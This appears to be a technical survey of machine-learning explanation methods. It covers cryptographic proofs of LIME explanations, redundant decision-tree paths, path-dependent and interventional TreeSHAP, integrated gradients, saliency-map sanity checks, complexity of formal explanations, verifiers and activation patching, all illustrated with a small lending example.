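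*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition under which random cases are enough to estimate the average answer around each case, whatever the population. The result applies to explanations in which *g* always gives the same answer. Estimation is impossible if, for example, there is no limit to how many cases can lie outside one another's regions while each has a case with the opposite answer in its own region. This can happen even if the auditor knows the model completely, because the average also depends on how common each kind of case is, and learning that takes data about the people the model judges.

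### Proving where an explanation came from

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. Companies often refuse this access to keep their models secret. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to check explanations without revealing the model.

The bank publishes a *commitment*, a string of characters computed from the model's weights. Nobody can recover the weights from the string, and the bank cannot later substitute other weights that match it. For each decision, the bank then supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets the customer verify that the bank correctly ran an agreed explanation method on the committed weights, without revealing anything else about them.

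ExpProof uses this approach with LIME. The bank must commit to a secret random number in advance, and the customer sends another. The two numbers determine the variations, so the bank can't choose the ones that make its decision look best. The proof covers the model's answer to each variation and confirms that the reported formula is close to the best possible fit.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on neural networks with two layers of 16 units and on forests of five or six trees, using three standard data sets, two of them about credit. For the networks and ordinary LIME, the bank's computer took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof of about 13 kilobytes, which the customer's computer checked in about 0.12 seconds. Producing a proof took almost 5 minutes for a version of LIME that first looks for a nearby case with the opposite answer. These models are tiny by current standards,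 so we can infer little from these times about how long the process would take for a large one.

The commitment would stop the lender with the secret age rule from inventing a new tree for each applicant. It would not guarantee that age appears in the explanation, because LIME reports only the features with the largest numbers (five in these experiments). A valid proof shows that the bank calculated LIME's numbers correctly, but it doesn't make the explanation informative. A customer may still be wrong to infer from those numbers that a higher income would have changed the decision.

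*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) also describes a way to check an explanation with less computation than it takes to produce one. It deals with a different kind of explanation, which estimates how a prediction would change if the model had learned from different data. Producing one can mean retraining the model many times. The checker also has to retrain the model, but the number of times depends only on the accuracy required, not on the size of the data set. The checker therefore needs the means to train models, which is far more than black-box access.

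Yadav and colleagues point out that a bank could get around their system by training a biased model so that its explanations look harmless, and then committing to that model. Preventing this requires a proof of how the bank trained the model. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides such proofs for XGBoost, a widely used program for building ensembles of decision trees. A valid proof shows that the bank has a data set from which the standard training procedure produces the committed model. This rules out a special procedure that rewards harmless-looking explanations, but it does not show that the data were fair. If a bank's past loan officers turned away older applicants, the bank could use the standard procedure to train on their decisions and still produce a valid proof.

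## What do the structure and node statistics of a decision tree add?

A decision tree's file shows the order of its tests, which querying the tree cannot reveal. The file usually also contains statistics left over from training, which the tree does not use to make decisions but several popular explanation methods depend on.

Yang (2021), in *Fast TreeSHAP*, lists the contents of a typical stored tree: the feature and threshold for each test, the two nodes that follow it, a value for each leaf, and the *cover* of each node, which is the number of training cases that reached it. Some files also give a *node probability*, the share of those cases that belong to the predicted class. If the lender's 100 past applicants are the training cases, the income-first tree contains the following:

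| Item | In the income-first tree | What it lets an explanation system say |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and branches | Income, then default record | The order of the tests, and the path of any applicant |
| Leaf values | 1 for approve, 0 for refuse | Together with the tests, how the answer depends on the inputs |
| Cover | 100 at the root, 50 after a high income, 40 at the approval leaf | How many past applicants went each way |
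| Node probability | 0.40, 0.80, 1.00 along the path to approval | How common approval was among them |

Deleting the covers and node probabilities wouldn't change any applicant's decision. These numbers describe past applicants, and only as finely as the tree divides them. The income-first tree sends all 50 low earners to one leaf, so its file doesn't show how many of them had a past default, which matters for one of the methods below.

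### A true path can include irrelevant tests

Running a tree produces a faithful trace without extra work, because the path is the record of what the program did. Suppose someone with a high income and a past default applies to the lender with the income-first tree. The trace is "income high, past default, refuse". This correctly explains the process, but an applicant who takes it as a list of reasons will wonder why a high income counted against them.

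Let *x*₁ = 1 if the applicant's income is low and *x*₂ = 1 if the applicant has a past default. The lender refuses if either is 1. A set of input values is a *sufficient reason* if it fixes the output whatever the other inputs are. For an applicant with a high income and a past default, the default is a sufficient reason for the refusal. The tree tests *x*₁ first, so its trace also includes the high income, which isn't needed for the refusal. The default-first tree has the same fault when it refuses a low earner with a clean record, because its trace includes the clean record.

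Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, call a path redundant if some of its features could take any value without changing the answer. They prove that better learning programs can't always avoid such paths. One example is a function that is true when at least one of *m* features is true. Whichever feature the tree tests first, the answer is settled if that feature is true, and otherwise the same problem remains with one feature fewer. A case where only the last feature tested is true must therefore pass through all *m* tests, even though that feature is enough to determine the answer. With 20 features, 19 of the values on that path are irrelevant. Their earlier paper, *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), had already shown that a path can be arbitrarily longer than a minimal sufficient reason.

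Izza and colleagues also measured how often this happens in trees that two learning programs built from 67 public datasets. On average, 32.1 per cent of the paths were redundant in trees from Interpretable AI, a program designed to produce readable trees, and 46.9 per cent in trees from an older program called ITI. Interpretable AI's tree for a lending dataset had 23 paths, of which 73 per cent were redundant, and the redundant ones covered 80 per cent of all possible inputs. Some researchers have built programs that search for the best small tree, partly to make the result easier to understand. Izza and colleagues checked published examples of these trees and found that between 55 and 75 per cent of the paths were redundant.

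One of those small trees predicts the outcome of noughts and crosses from the board. A path in it specifies the contents of five squares, but crosses in the top-right and bottom-right corners are enough to determine the tree's answer. Those two crosses do not win the game, so the sufficient reason is a fact about the tree, which is right only 83 per cent of the time.

Removing the irrelevant tests is quick. For the applicant with the high income and the past default, it works like this:

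1. Let income take any value, and keep the past default fixed.
2. Look for a path to a different answer that is still open. The only approval leaf requires a clean record, so there is none, and income can stay out of the explanation.
3. Let the default record take any value too. The approval leaf is now within reach, so the default record must go back in.

The procedure took at most 0.4 seconds for each tree from Interpretable AI, while learning a tree took up to 38 minutes. The procedure needs more than the trace, because step 2 checks branches that the applicant never entered. The log "income high, past default, refuse" would be the same if the tree approved low earners with a past default, but income would then have mattered.

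Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees are not interpretable if interpretable means having short explanations. That is a fair criticism of treating a path as a list of reasons, but it doesn't apply to using the path as a record of steps. An engineer tracing a fault may want that record to include the irrelevant tests.

Shortening a path also requires choosing among reasons. In a tree for an insurance dataset, one path of length 10 contained 39 minimal sufficient reasons, each with two to four features. All 39 are true, and nothing in the tree singles one out as *the* reason. A path can also miss reasons, as when the income-first tree never checked the low earner's past default.

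McTavish and colleagues propose discarding the order of the tests. They turn a tree into a pair of minimal logical formulas, one for each answer. For the lender, these are "approve if income is high and there is no past default" and "refuse if income is low or there is a past default". All trees that compute the same function give the same pair. A minimal formula can omit some sufficient reasons (in one of their examples it lists two of three), so they also describe a longer form that lists them all. These formulas are good input-output explanations, but they don't show which test the program ran first.

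### Crediting each test with the change in probability

Applicants often want to know how much each feature counted as well as which ones did. The node probabilities offer an easy way to put numbers on this. Start with the probability at the root, follow the applicant's path, and credit each change to the feature that the tree has just tested. For an approved applicant, the two trees give:

- **Income-first:** 0.40 at the root, 0.80 after income, 1.00 after the default record. Income gets 0.40 and the default record gets 0.20.
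- **Default-first:** 0.40 at the root, 0.67 after the default record, 1.00 after income. The default record gets 0.27 and income gets 0.33.

The credits always add up to the last probability minus the first, a difference of 0.60 here. Each credit is the change in the approval rate among comparable past applicants after one test. The credits accurately describe the tree and its training data, but the program only ran two tests and read off an answer, without keeping a running estimate.

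In *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) trace this method to Ando Saabas and note that XGBoost had adopted it. They object that a feature can lose credit when a model changes to rely on it more. They illustrate this with two trees that score patients on fever and cough. Suppose a quarter of the patients have both symptoms, a quarter have only fever, a quarter have only cough and a quarter have neither. The first tree tests fever, then cough, and gives 80 to patients with both and 0 to everyone else. For a patient with both symptoms, the average score rises from 20 to 40 after the fever test and to 80 after the cough test, so cough gets 40.

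Suppose every patient with a cough now gets 10 more points, and the new tree tests cough first. The average goes from 25 to 50 after the cough test and then to 90, so cough gets credit for only 25 points. Cough matters more than before but gets less credit because the tree tests it earlier. To fix this, Lundberg and Lee used Shapley values, which don't depend on a single order. Cough's Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

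### Path-dependent TreeSHAP

Lundberg and Lee's method, now known as *path-dependent TreeSHAP*, uses the covers to estimate the output when only some of the features are known:

1. Start at the root.
2. If the node tests a known feature, follow the applicant's branch.
3. If it tests an unknown feature, follow both branches, and give each a weight equal to its share of the node's cover.
4. Multiply the weights along each route, multiply the result by the value of the leaf at the end, and add up the leaves.

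In the lender's trees, only the approval leaf has a value other than 0, so the estimate is the product of the weights on the path to that leaf. In the income-first tree, 50 of 100 past applicants pass the income test, and 40 of those 50 pass the default test. With nothing known, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If income is known, the first weight becomes 1 and the estimate is 0.80. If only the clean record is known, the second weight becomes 1 and the estimate is 0.50. In the default-first tree, the weights are 60/100 for the default test and 40/60 for the income test.

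| What is known | Income-first tree | Default-first tree |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| High income | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| No past default | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Two features can be revealed in two orders, so each feature's credit is the average of two changes in the estimate. In the income-first tree, revealing income first raises the estimate by 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40, and revealing it second raises it by 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50, so income gets 0.45. The default record gets the average of 0.10 and 0.20, which is 0.15. In the default-first tree, income gets the average of 0.20 and 0.33, which is 0.27, and the default record gets the average of 0.27 and 0.40, which is 0.33.

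Lundberg and Lee's algorithm avoids repeating this for every subset of features by going through the tree once and tracking what proportion of all the subsets flows down to each leaf. For a single tree, its running time grows with the number of leaves and the square of the depth.

The estimate is not quite the conditional expectation that Lundberg and Lee describe, which would be the average output among people who share the known features. In the income-first tree, the estimate for a high income is correct, because 80 per cent of high earners in the lender's records were approved. The estimate for a clean record is 0.50, although 40 of the 60 people with clean records were approved, which is 67 per cent. This estimate is wrong because, at the root, the method splits an applicant of unknown income evenly between the branches. Half of *all* past applicants had high incomes, but the share is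 higher among people with clean records. In the default-first tree, the estimate for a clean record is correct at 0.67, but the estimate for a high income is 0.60 instead of 0.80. True conditional expectations would give income 0.37 and the default record 0.23, and neither tree's covers produce those figures.

### Interventional TreeSHAP

*Interventional TreeSHAP* replaces the covers with background data, usually a sample of past cases. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) explains the method as the answer to a contrastive question, such as why a model gives one person a higher risk of stroke than another. For each reference person in the background data, the method starts with that person's features, changes them one by one to the applicant's, and credits each change in the output to the feature that caused it. It then averages each feature's credit over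 all possible orders of the changes and over all the reference people.

Take a reference person with a low income and a past default. Changing only one of these features has no effect, and changing the other then turns a refusal into an approval. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit. If the reference person already has a clean record, income gets all of it. For the approved applicant and the lender's 100 records:

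| Reference person | Number | Credit to income | Credit to default record |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, no past default | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| High income, past default | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Low income, no past default | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Low income, past default | 30 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Average over all 100** | | **0.35** | **0.25** |

Nothing in this table depends on the order of the tests, so both trees give the same credits. What the structure of a tree contributes is speed. Instead of trying every mixture of the two people's features, the algorithm visits each leaf and asks which mixtures could reach it. If there is a test on the way that neither person passes, none can. The same is true if the path needs one feature to have both people's values at once. Otherwise, a mixture reaches the leaf only if it takes a particular *p* features from the applicant and a particular *q* from the reference person.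 If the leaf has the value *v* and C is the number of ways to choose *p* things from *p* + *q*, then each of the *p* features gets

*v* / (*p* · C)

and each of the *q* features gets −*v* / (*q* · C).

*From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) gives a medical example in which a leaf with the value 4 requires an age under 55 and a sugar level of at least 75. The patient is 35 with a sugar level of 60, and the reference person is 60 with a sugar level of 80. Only a mixture with the patient's age and the reference person's sugar level reaches the leaf, so *p* and *q* are both 1 and C is 2. The leaf adds 2 to the credit for age and subtracts 2 from the credit for sugar.

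The lender's file does not contain enough information for these calculations, because the income-first tree leaves out how many of the 50 low earners had clean records. If that number is *n*, the credit to income is 0.25 + *n*/200 and the credit to the default record is 0.35 − *n*/200. *n* could be anything from 0 to 50, so from the stored tree we can tell only that income gets between 0.25 and 0.50, not which feature gets more. The records show that *n* is 20, which gives 0.35 for income and 0.25 for the default record.

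*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) shows that this problem is general. Interventional values depend on how common certain combinations of features are, and a tree usually divides the data too coarsely to record that. The exception is a symmetric tree, in which all nodes at the same depth run the same test, as in the ensembles the program CatBoost builds. If the lender's tree also tested the default record of low earners, it would have separate leaves for the 20 with clean records and the 30 without. The extra test wouldn't change any decision, but the file would contain everything needed to calculate interventional values.

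With other trees, the explanation system has to keep background data, and a small sample makes the credits imprecise. According to Filom and colleagues, the documentation for TreeSHAP recommends 100 to 1,000 cases. If the lender drew 100 cases at random from a large population like its past applicants, the standard error of income's 0.35 credit would be about 0.04.

### Which question does each number answer?

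The three methods give the approved applicant five different pairs of credits, each of which adds up to 0.60:

| Method | Income-first tree (income, default) | Default-first tree (income, default) | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in node probability | 0.40, 0.20 | 0.33, 0.27 | How did the approval rate among past applicants change after each test on this path? |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | 0.45, 0.15 | 0.27, 0.33 | On average over all orders, how far does learning each feature move an estimate made from this tree's covers? |
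| Interventional TreeSHAP | 0.35, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.25 | How much of the difference between this applicant and past applicants is due to each feature? |

All five pairs are correct answers to their own questions, but none answers the question an applicant is most likely to ask. The tests and leaf values show, without any statistics, that either a loss of income or a default would turn the approval into a refusal. An applicant who sees only 0.45 for income and 0.15 for the default record may think that a default would do a third as much damage as a loss of income.

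### Is it a defect that equivalent trees get different credits?

Path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks income above the default record in one of the lender's trees and below it in the other. Filom and colleagues built two trees to show that this can happen even when a learning program would rate the trees almost equally. Their trees use two features and compute the same function, which has the value 1, 2 or 2.03 depending on the region. One tree tests *X*₁ first and the other tests *X*₂ first. Learning programs often choose tests by *Gini impurity*, the chance that two cases drawn at random from a node have different answers. After the tests on which the trees differ, the average impurity is about 0.32 in both. Yet for at least 27 per cent of the cases, path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks the two features in opposite orders in the two trees.

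Filom and colleagues consider this a defect. They endorse implementation invariance, the requirement that models which always give the same outputs should get the same attributions. They work at a financial company, and they point out that lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. If those factors come from path-dependent values, two lenders with identical policies could give the same applicant different reasons.

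That would not happen with the lender in this example. For someone with a high income and a past default, the default record gets −0.60 in the income-first tree and −0.50 in the default-first tree, while income gets a small positive credit in both. For someone who fails both tests, the features tie at −0.20 each. The ranking changes only for the 40 applicants who were approved, but the same may not be true of a larger model.

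Equivalent trees are also common. For each of four datasets, McTavish and colleagues looked for every tree that performed nearly as well as the best one. In data on whether 6,907 people were arrested again within two years of leaving prison, they found 12,785 such trees on average, but these computed only 2,135 different functions. In the other three datasets, the share of distinct functions was between 8 and 20 per cent. Even after they removed trivially redundant trees, no more than about 60 per cent of those left were distinct. They list SHAP among the methods that equivalent trees do not affect, which is true of interventional SHAP but not of path-dependent SHAP.

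However, an explanation that gives identical results for two equivalent trees would omit differences that can have consequences. If the lender pays a fee for each default record it looks up, the income-first tree costs half as much to run, because only half of the applicants reach the default test. The order of the tests may also reflect a real pattern in the data. Testing income first leaves an average Gini impurity of 0.16 in the lender's records, compared with 0.27 for testing the default record first. A program that picks the best available test at each step would therefore build the income-first tree, and the extra credit to income would partly reflect that income separates past applicants better.

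But this is a weak argument for path-dependent values. A reader can't recover the order of the tests from the numbers 0.45 and 0.15. The numbers also depend on the covers, which play no part in the decision. If the lender kept the tree but updated the covers with this year's applicants, the credits would change even though every step of the program stayed the same. Anyone who wants to know the order can read the trace, but explaining the policy requires a method that ignores the order. The practical advantage of path-dependent values is that they can be computed from the stored tree alone, when no background data are available. An honest report of these values would name the tree and the training data they depend on.

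### When there are hundreds of trees

Most models explained with TreeSHAP are ensembles. Yang, who worked at LinkedIn, describes a forest of 400 trees with up to 12 tests on each path, so a single answer can involve up to 4,800 tests. An explanation system could list them all accurately, but nobody could use the list to understand the answer. Davis had expected the same difficulty with numerical programs.

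The paths through individual trees can also fail to show why an ensemble reached its decision. Suppose three one-test trees vote on a loan. One votes to approve if income is high, another if there is no past default, and the third if the applicant owns a home. An applicant with a high income and no past default, but no home, gets two of the three votes. The sufficient reason for the approval is the high income and the lack of a default together, since they secure a majority however the third tree votes. None of the three paths contains both conditions. Izza and colleagues' procedure can't find this reason by checking each tree separately, because no single tree determines the final answer.

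Shapley values are easier to combine. If an ensemble averages or adds its trees' outputs, its Shapley values are the average or sum of the trees' Shapley values. Under the interventional method, features that a tree does not test get no credit from it, so the explanation system can ignore most features for most trees. But the total does not show how the credit arose. A total near zero may mean that no tree tested the feature, or that large positive and negative credits from different trees cancelled out.

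Many boosted ensembles add up the outputs of their trees to get the *log-odds* of a probability *p*, which is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The credits add up on that scale too. A credit of 1 raises an applicant's chance of approval from 50 per cent to 73 per cent, but raises a 95 per cent chance only to about 98 per cent. A lender that presented these credits as percentage points would be explaining the decision falsely, even though the credits were calculated correctly.

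For years, computing time also limited what people could ask. Yang reports that explaining 20 million cases with the forest of 400 trees could take 15 hours on a server with 100 processor cores. His two faster versions of path-dependent TreeSHAP ran about 1.5 and 2.5 times as fast as the original. The interventional method was even slower with a large background, because a direct implementation compares every case with every reference person. This is one reason users settled for a few hundred reference cases and accepted the sampling error.

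Nadel and Wettenstein have largely removed that obstacle with WOODELF, a program that calculates both forms of TreeSHAP exactly with a single algorithm. For each leaf, it uses a string of ones and zeros to record which tests on the path a person would pass. People with the same string are interchangeable for that leaf. The program then writes the conditions for reaching the leaf as a logical formula, like the one in the example about age and sugar, and calculates the credits from it.

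On a dataset with 127 features, WOODELF explained 3 million cases against a background of 5 million in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a graphics processor. The best earlier method needed 44 minutes. Comparing each pair separately would have meant 15 trillion comparisons.

With a background of that size, sampling error is negligible, but someone still has to decide which applicants to include. The approved applicant's credits of 0.35 and 0.25 come from comparing them with all 100 past applicants. If the lender compared the same applicant with only the 60 it had refused, the exact credits would be 0.58 and 0.42.

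## What can be explained from a neural network's weights and activations?

A neural network's weights determine its output for every input, but the file that stores them contains no reasons for those outputs. A decision tree's file at least includes the name of the feature that each node tests. A weight deep inside a network is only a number on the connection between two unlabelled units.

The lender's threshold unit approves an applicant when *a* + *b* exceeds 1.5. A slightly larger network makes the same decisions in a different way. It has two *hidden units*, which sit between the inputs and the output. Each one calculates a sum and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on 0 if it is not, a function called ReLU:

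*h*₁ = ReLU(1 − *a*), which is 1 if income is not high

*h*₂ = ReLU(1 − *b*), which is 1 if there is a past default

The output unit approves if 0.5 − *h*₁ − *h*₂ is above 0, which happens only when neither detector is active. Queries would not distinguish this detector network from the threshold unit, even if they could include fractions between 0 and 1, because within that range both approve exactly when *a* + *b* is above 1.5. But the process explanation "the program checked separately for a low income and for a past default, and found neither" is true of the detector network and false of the threshold unit, which adds the two features in a single step.

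The difference would matter if someone changed the scale of the inputs. The threshold unit would approve an applicant with an income of 2 and a past default, because 2 + 0 exceeds 1.5. The detector network would reject the same applicant, because income cannot switch off *h*₂. Anyone who can read the weights can foresee this. It is easy here because each hidden unit has one input, whereas a unit in a large network may have thousands.

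### What gradients measure

Some input-output explanations also take much less computation with access to the weights. With only black-box access, an explanation system has to estimate the gradient, or rate of change, by changing each input slightly in turn, which takes about 10,000 queries for an image of 100 × 100 pixels. With the weights, it can compute the gradient for every pixel in a single backward pass through the network.

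A gradient describes the effect of very small changes in an input, so it can fail to show how much the input contributed to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this problem, called *saturation*, with the function *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), which is 1 minus the lender's income detector. Suppose *x* is income, scaled so that 1 counts as high, and an applicant has an income of 2. The function rises from 0 to 1 as income goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that, so the gradient at 2 is zero. A little more income would not change the output, but income did contribute to it, because with no income the output would have been 0 instead of 1.

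*Integrated gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, avoids saturation by adding up gradients along a straight line from a *baseline* input *x′* to the actual input *x*. The baseline stands for the absence of any features, such as a black image. If *F* is the network's output, the credit for feature *i* is

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) · ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*xᵢ* dα

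where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the applicant with an income of 2 and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 gives income a credit of 1, which is the whole change in the output, as completeness requires. In practice, the calculation takes 20 to 300 gradients.

With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives a black pixel no credit, even if the network depends on its being black, because the formula multiplies by *xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*. The choice of a straight line from the baseline to the input also affects the result. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, and these rise from 0 to 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that reaches 1, because it is the smaller one all along the line. Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admit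 that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective. They also argued that only their method satisfied certain conditions, but other researchers found counterexamples, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives corrected sets of conditions. Even if only one method satisfied such conditions, that would not make its credits a guide to what a small change in the input would do. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that this inference is unreliable.

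Sundararajan and colleagues also required implementation invariance, which path-dependent TreeSHAP fails for the lender's two trees. Integrated gradients therefore assigns the same credit in both of the lender's networks. When an approved applicant is compared with a baseline that has neither feature, the score rises from −1.5 to 0.5, and income and the default record each get a credit of 1. Although integrated gradients uses the weights, nobody can tell from its result which of the two processes ran.

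### Does the explanation depend on what the network learned?

Researchers often display gradients and similar scores as a *saliency map*, a picture that highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. A map that outlines a bird looks much like a drawing of the bird's edges, so it could seem to explain the answer "bird" even if it had nothing to do with the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of whether such maps depend on the network at all.

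"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports two tests of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a classifier's output. The first replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. The second shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. A map that shows what the network learned should change a great deal in both tests.

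When the weights were randomized, plain gradients changed, as did the maps from GradCAM. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, barely changed. With integrated gradients, the signs of the credits were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of the bird remained visible, partly because the formula multiplies by the input's difference from the baseline and so carries over the structure of the image. An explanation that would look the same whatever the weights were has the fault that Moore and Paris found in canned text.

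Later work has weakened the case for using the tests to rank methods, because the outcome in 2018 depended partly on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) identified two further problems with the randomisation test. The measure of similarity between maps favours noise, so a method that produced random dots would get one of the best scores. Also, randomising only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If those lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues covered up parts of the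 image to see which ones affected the output, Guided Backpropagation did much better than plain or integrated gradients. Passing the randomisation test is therefore weak evidence that a map is faithful, though failing it is still a reason to ask what the map depends on.

The idea has been more useful as a check on newer methods. A *sparse autoencoder* is an extra network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few items, called *latents*, from a large dictionary. A language model then describes each latent, and researchers score the description by how well it predicts where in a text the latent is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and to copies with random weights. In many settings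 the trained models and the random copies had similar scores, especially for the larger models.

The descriptions of the random models' latents may still have been true. These latents tended to respond to one word or a few, and a random network can distinguish words without having learned anything about them. In the trained models, latents in later layers were less tied to single words, but the scores did not reflect this difference. A high score therefore supports a claim about when a latent is active, but not the claim that it represents a concept learned in training.

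### Why a complete set of weights may not yield an answer

Saliency maps are approximate, but a network's weights determine exact answers to three questions about an output: whether a given set of input values is a sufficient reason for it, what the smallest sufficient reason is, and how few features would have to change to flip it. Computing these answers can take too long to be practical.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard these questions are for models with yes-or-no features, and added a fourth question about counting:

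| Question | Decision trees | Linear threshold units | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of values a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most *k* values? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most *k* features flip the output? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
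| How many inputs with these values get approved? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, such as its square. Under standard assumptions, any method for the other entries requires work that grows much faster in the worst case. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder than NP-complete or coNP-complete ones.

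For a linear unit, the three explanation questions are easy because each feature has a fixed importance. Suppose another lender's unit has weights of 5, 3, 2 and 1 and approves a loan when the total exceeds 5.5, and an applicant has all four features. Adding features in order of weight, largest first, gives the smallest sufficient reason. The feature worth 5 is not enough without the others, but the features worth 5 and 3 total 8, which is enough even without the other two. Removing features in the same order gives the smallest change that reverses the decision. Without the feature worth 5, the total is 6 and the unit still approves the loan. Without the feature worth 3 as well, the total is 3 and the unit rejects the application.

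In a multilayer network, the importance of a feature can depend on all the others. Barceló and colleagues show that ReLU units can act as logic gates. ReLU(1 − *x*) computes NOT, which is what the lender's two detectors do, and ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) computes AND. With enough such units, a network can represent any logical formula, so answering a question about the network may require solving a hard logic problem. One counterexample is enough to show that a set of values is not a sufficient reason, but showing that it is one requires ruling out counterexamples among all combinations of values for the other features. Finding the smallest sufficient reason also requires searching through possible sets and checking each one this way.

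The table also shows that some explanations are hard to find even for trees. Izza and colleagues give a fast procedure for finding a sufficient reason from which nothing can be dropped, but a shorter one may exist, and finding the shortest is NP-complete. Explaining a network can also get harder with depth. Under a further assumption and a limit on the precision of the weights, Barceló and colleagues prove that the smallest change is strictly easier to find in networks with 6 layers than in networks with 36.

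### Asking for less than certainty

A sufficient reason must hold for every possible input, including applicants who could never exist. *Hard to Explain* (2024) studies the same kinds of question for realistic inputs only. Another way to relax the requirement is to ask only that the fixed values determine the output with probability at least δ.

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, found that the relaxed question is hard for a single decision and much easier for a model's behaviour as a whole. The lender's 100 records show why a single decision is hard. Take an applicant with a high income and a past default, who was refused. With no features fixed, a random past applicant was also refused 60 per cent of the time. With income fixed at "high", the figure drops to 20 per cent, and with the default fixed as well, it rises to 100 per cent. Fixing another feature can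 therefore lower the probability, so a program can't simply drop features one at a time until the probability falls below δ, because some smaller set might still work.

Averaged over all applicants, the probability never falls when another feature is fixed. For the lender it is 52 per cent with nothing fixed, 73 per cent with the default record fixed, 84 per cent with income fixed and 100 per cent with both. If δ is 0.8, income alone is enough. Bassan and colleagues prove that, for a fixed set of records, an algorithm can find such a whole-model reason in polynomial time for any model, including a neural network. No feature can be dropped from the reason it finds. Doing the same for a single decision remains NP-hard. An explanation system may therefore be able to report which features usually settle a network's answers but not give an equally well-founded reason for refusing one customer.

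### What exact verifiers can handle

These results concern the worst case, and practical networks are sometimes easier to analyze. A *neural network verifier* is a program that tries to prove that no input in a given range produces a different answer. Most verifiers start by calculating the lowest and highest values each unit can take. In the lender's detector network, suppose income is fixed at 1 and the value for the default record can be anything from 0.6 to 1. Then *h*₁ is 0, *h*₂ is between 0 and 0.4, and the score is between 0.1 and 0.5. Because the score is always positive, the verifier has proved that the answer is always "approve". If the range is 0 to 1 instead, the score could be between −0.5 and 0.5, so the verifier has to split the range and examine the parts, or find an input that changes the answer.

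*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes how to turn a verifier into an explanation system. The system starts with all the input values fixed, frees one, and uses the verifier to check whether the answer can now change. If it can, the system fixes that value again. Otherwise, it leaves the value free. Once the system has tested every value, those still fixed form a sufficient reason for the answer, and none of them can be dropped. The free values may vary only within a chosen radius, so for an image the guarantee typically covers slightly altered pixels but not a different background.

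Verified explanations are practical only for fairly small networks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports times on the order of an hour per image for networks with tens of millions of weights, and those networks had been trained to be easy to verify. Reaching that size also required relaxing the definition of an explanation, so that features the verifier cannot settle are treated separately. Language models with billions of weights are at least a hundred times larger.

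Even a correct proof about a neural network may not quite describe the program that runs. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a report on a competition that ranked 13 verification tools, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain that many verifiers analyze networks as if their arithmetic were exact, while a computer rounds its numbers. Earlier competitions allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small margin, so one tool could prove that no counterexample existed, another could submit one, and the judges could count both as correct. The 2026 rules now require inputs to stay within their permitted range, but results very close to the boundary can still depend on the details of the computation.

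### Which parts of the network produced the answer?

Sufficient reasons and smallest changes are input-output explanations, however much of the network a verifier examines to find them. *Activation patching* is a way to investigate the process:

1. Run the network on one input and save its activations.
2. Run it on another input, but replace one activation, or a group of them, with the saved value.
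3. See whether the output changes.

The lender's detector network refuses an applicant with a low income and a clean record, for whom *h*₁ is 1 and *h*₂ is 0. Replacing *h*₁ with 0, its value for an approved applicant, raises the score to 0.5, and the network approves. Replacing *h*₂ in the same way changes nothing, so the refusal depended on *h*₁.

A patch that has no effect is harder to interpret. If the applicant also has a past default, both detectors are active, and either one can block the loan without the other. Someone who patched them one at a time might conclude that neither mattered, even though replacing both would change the decision.

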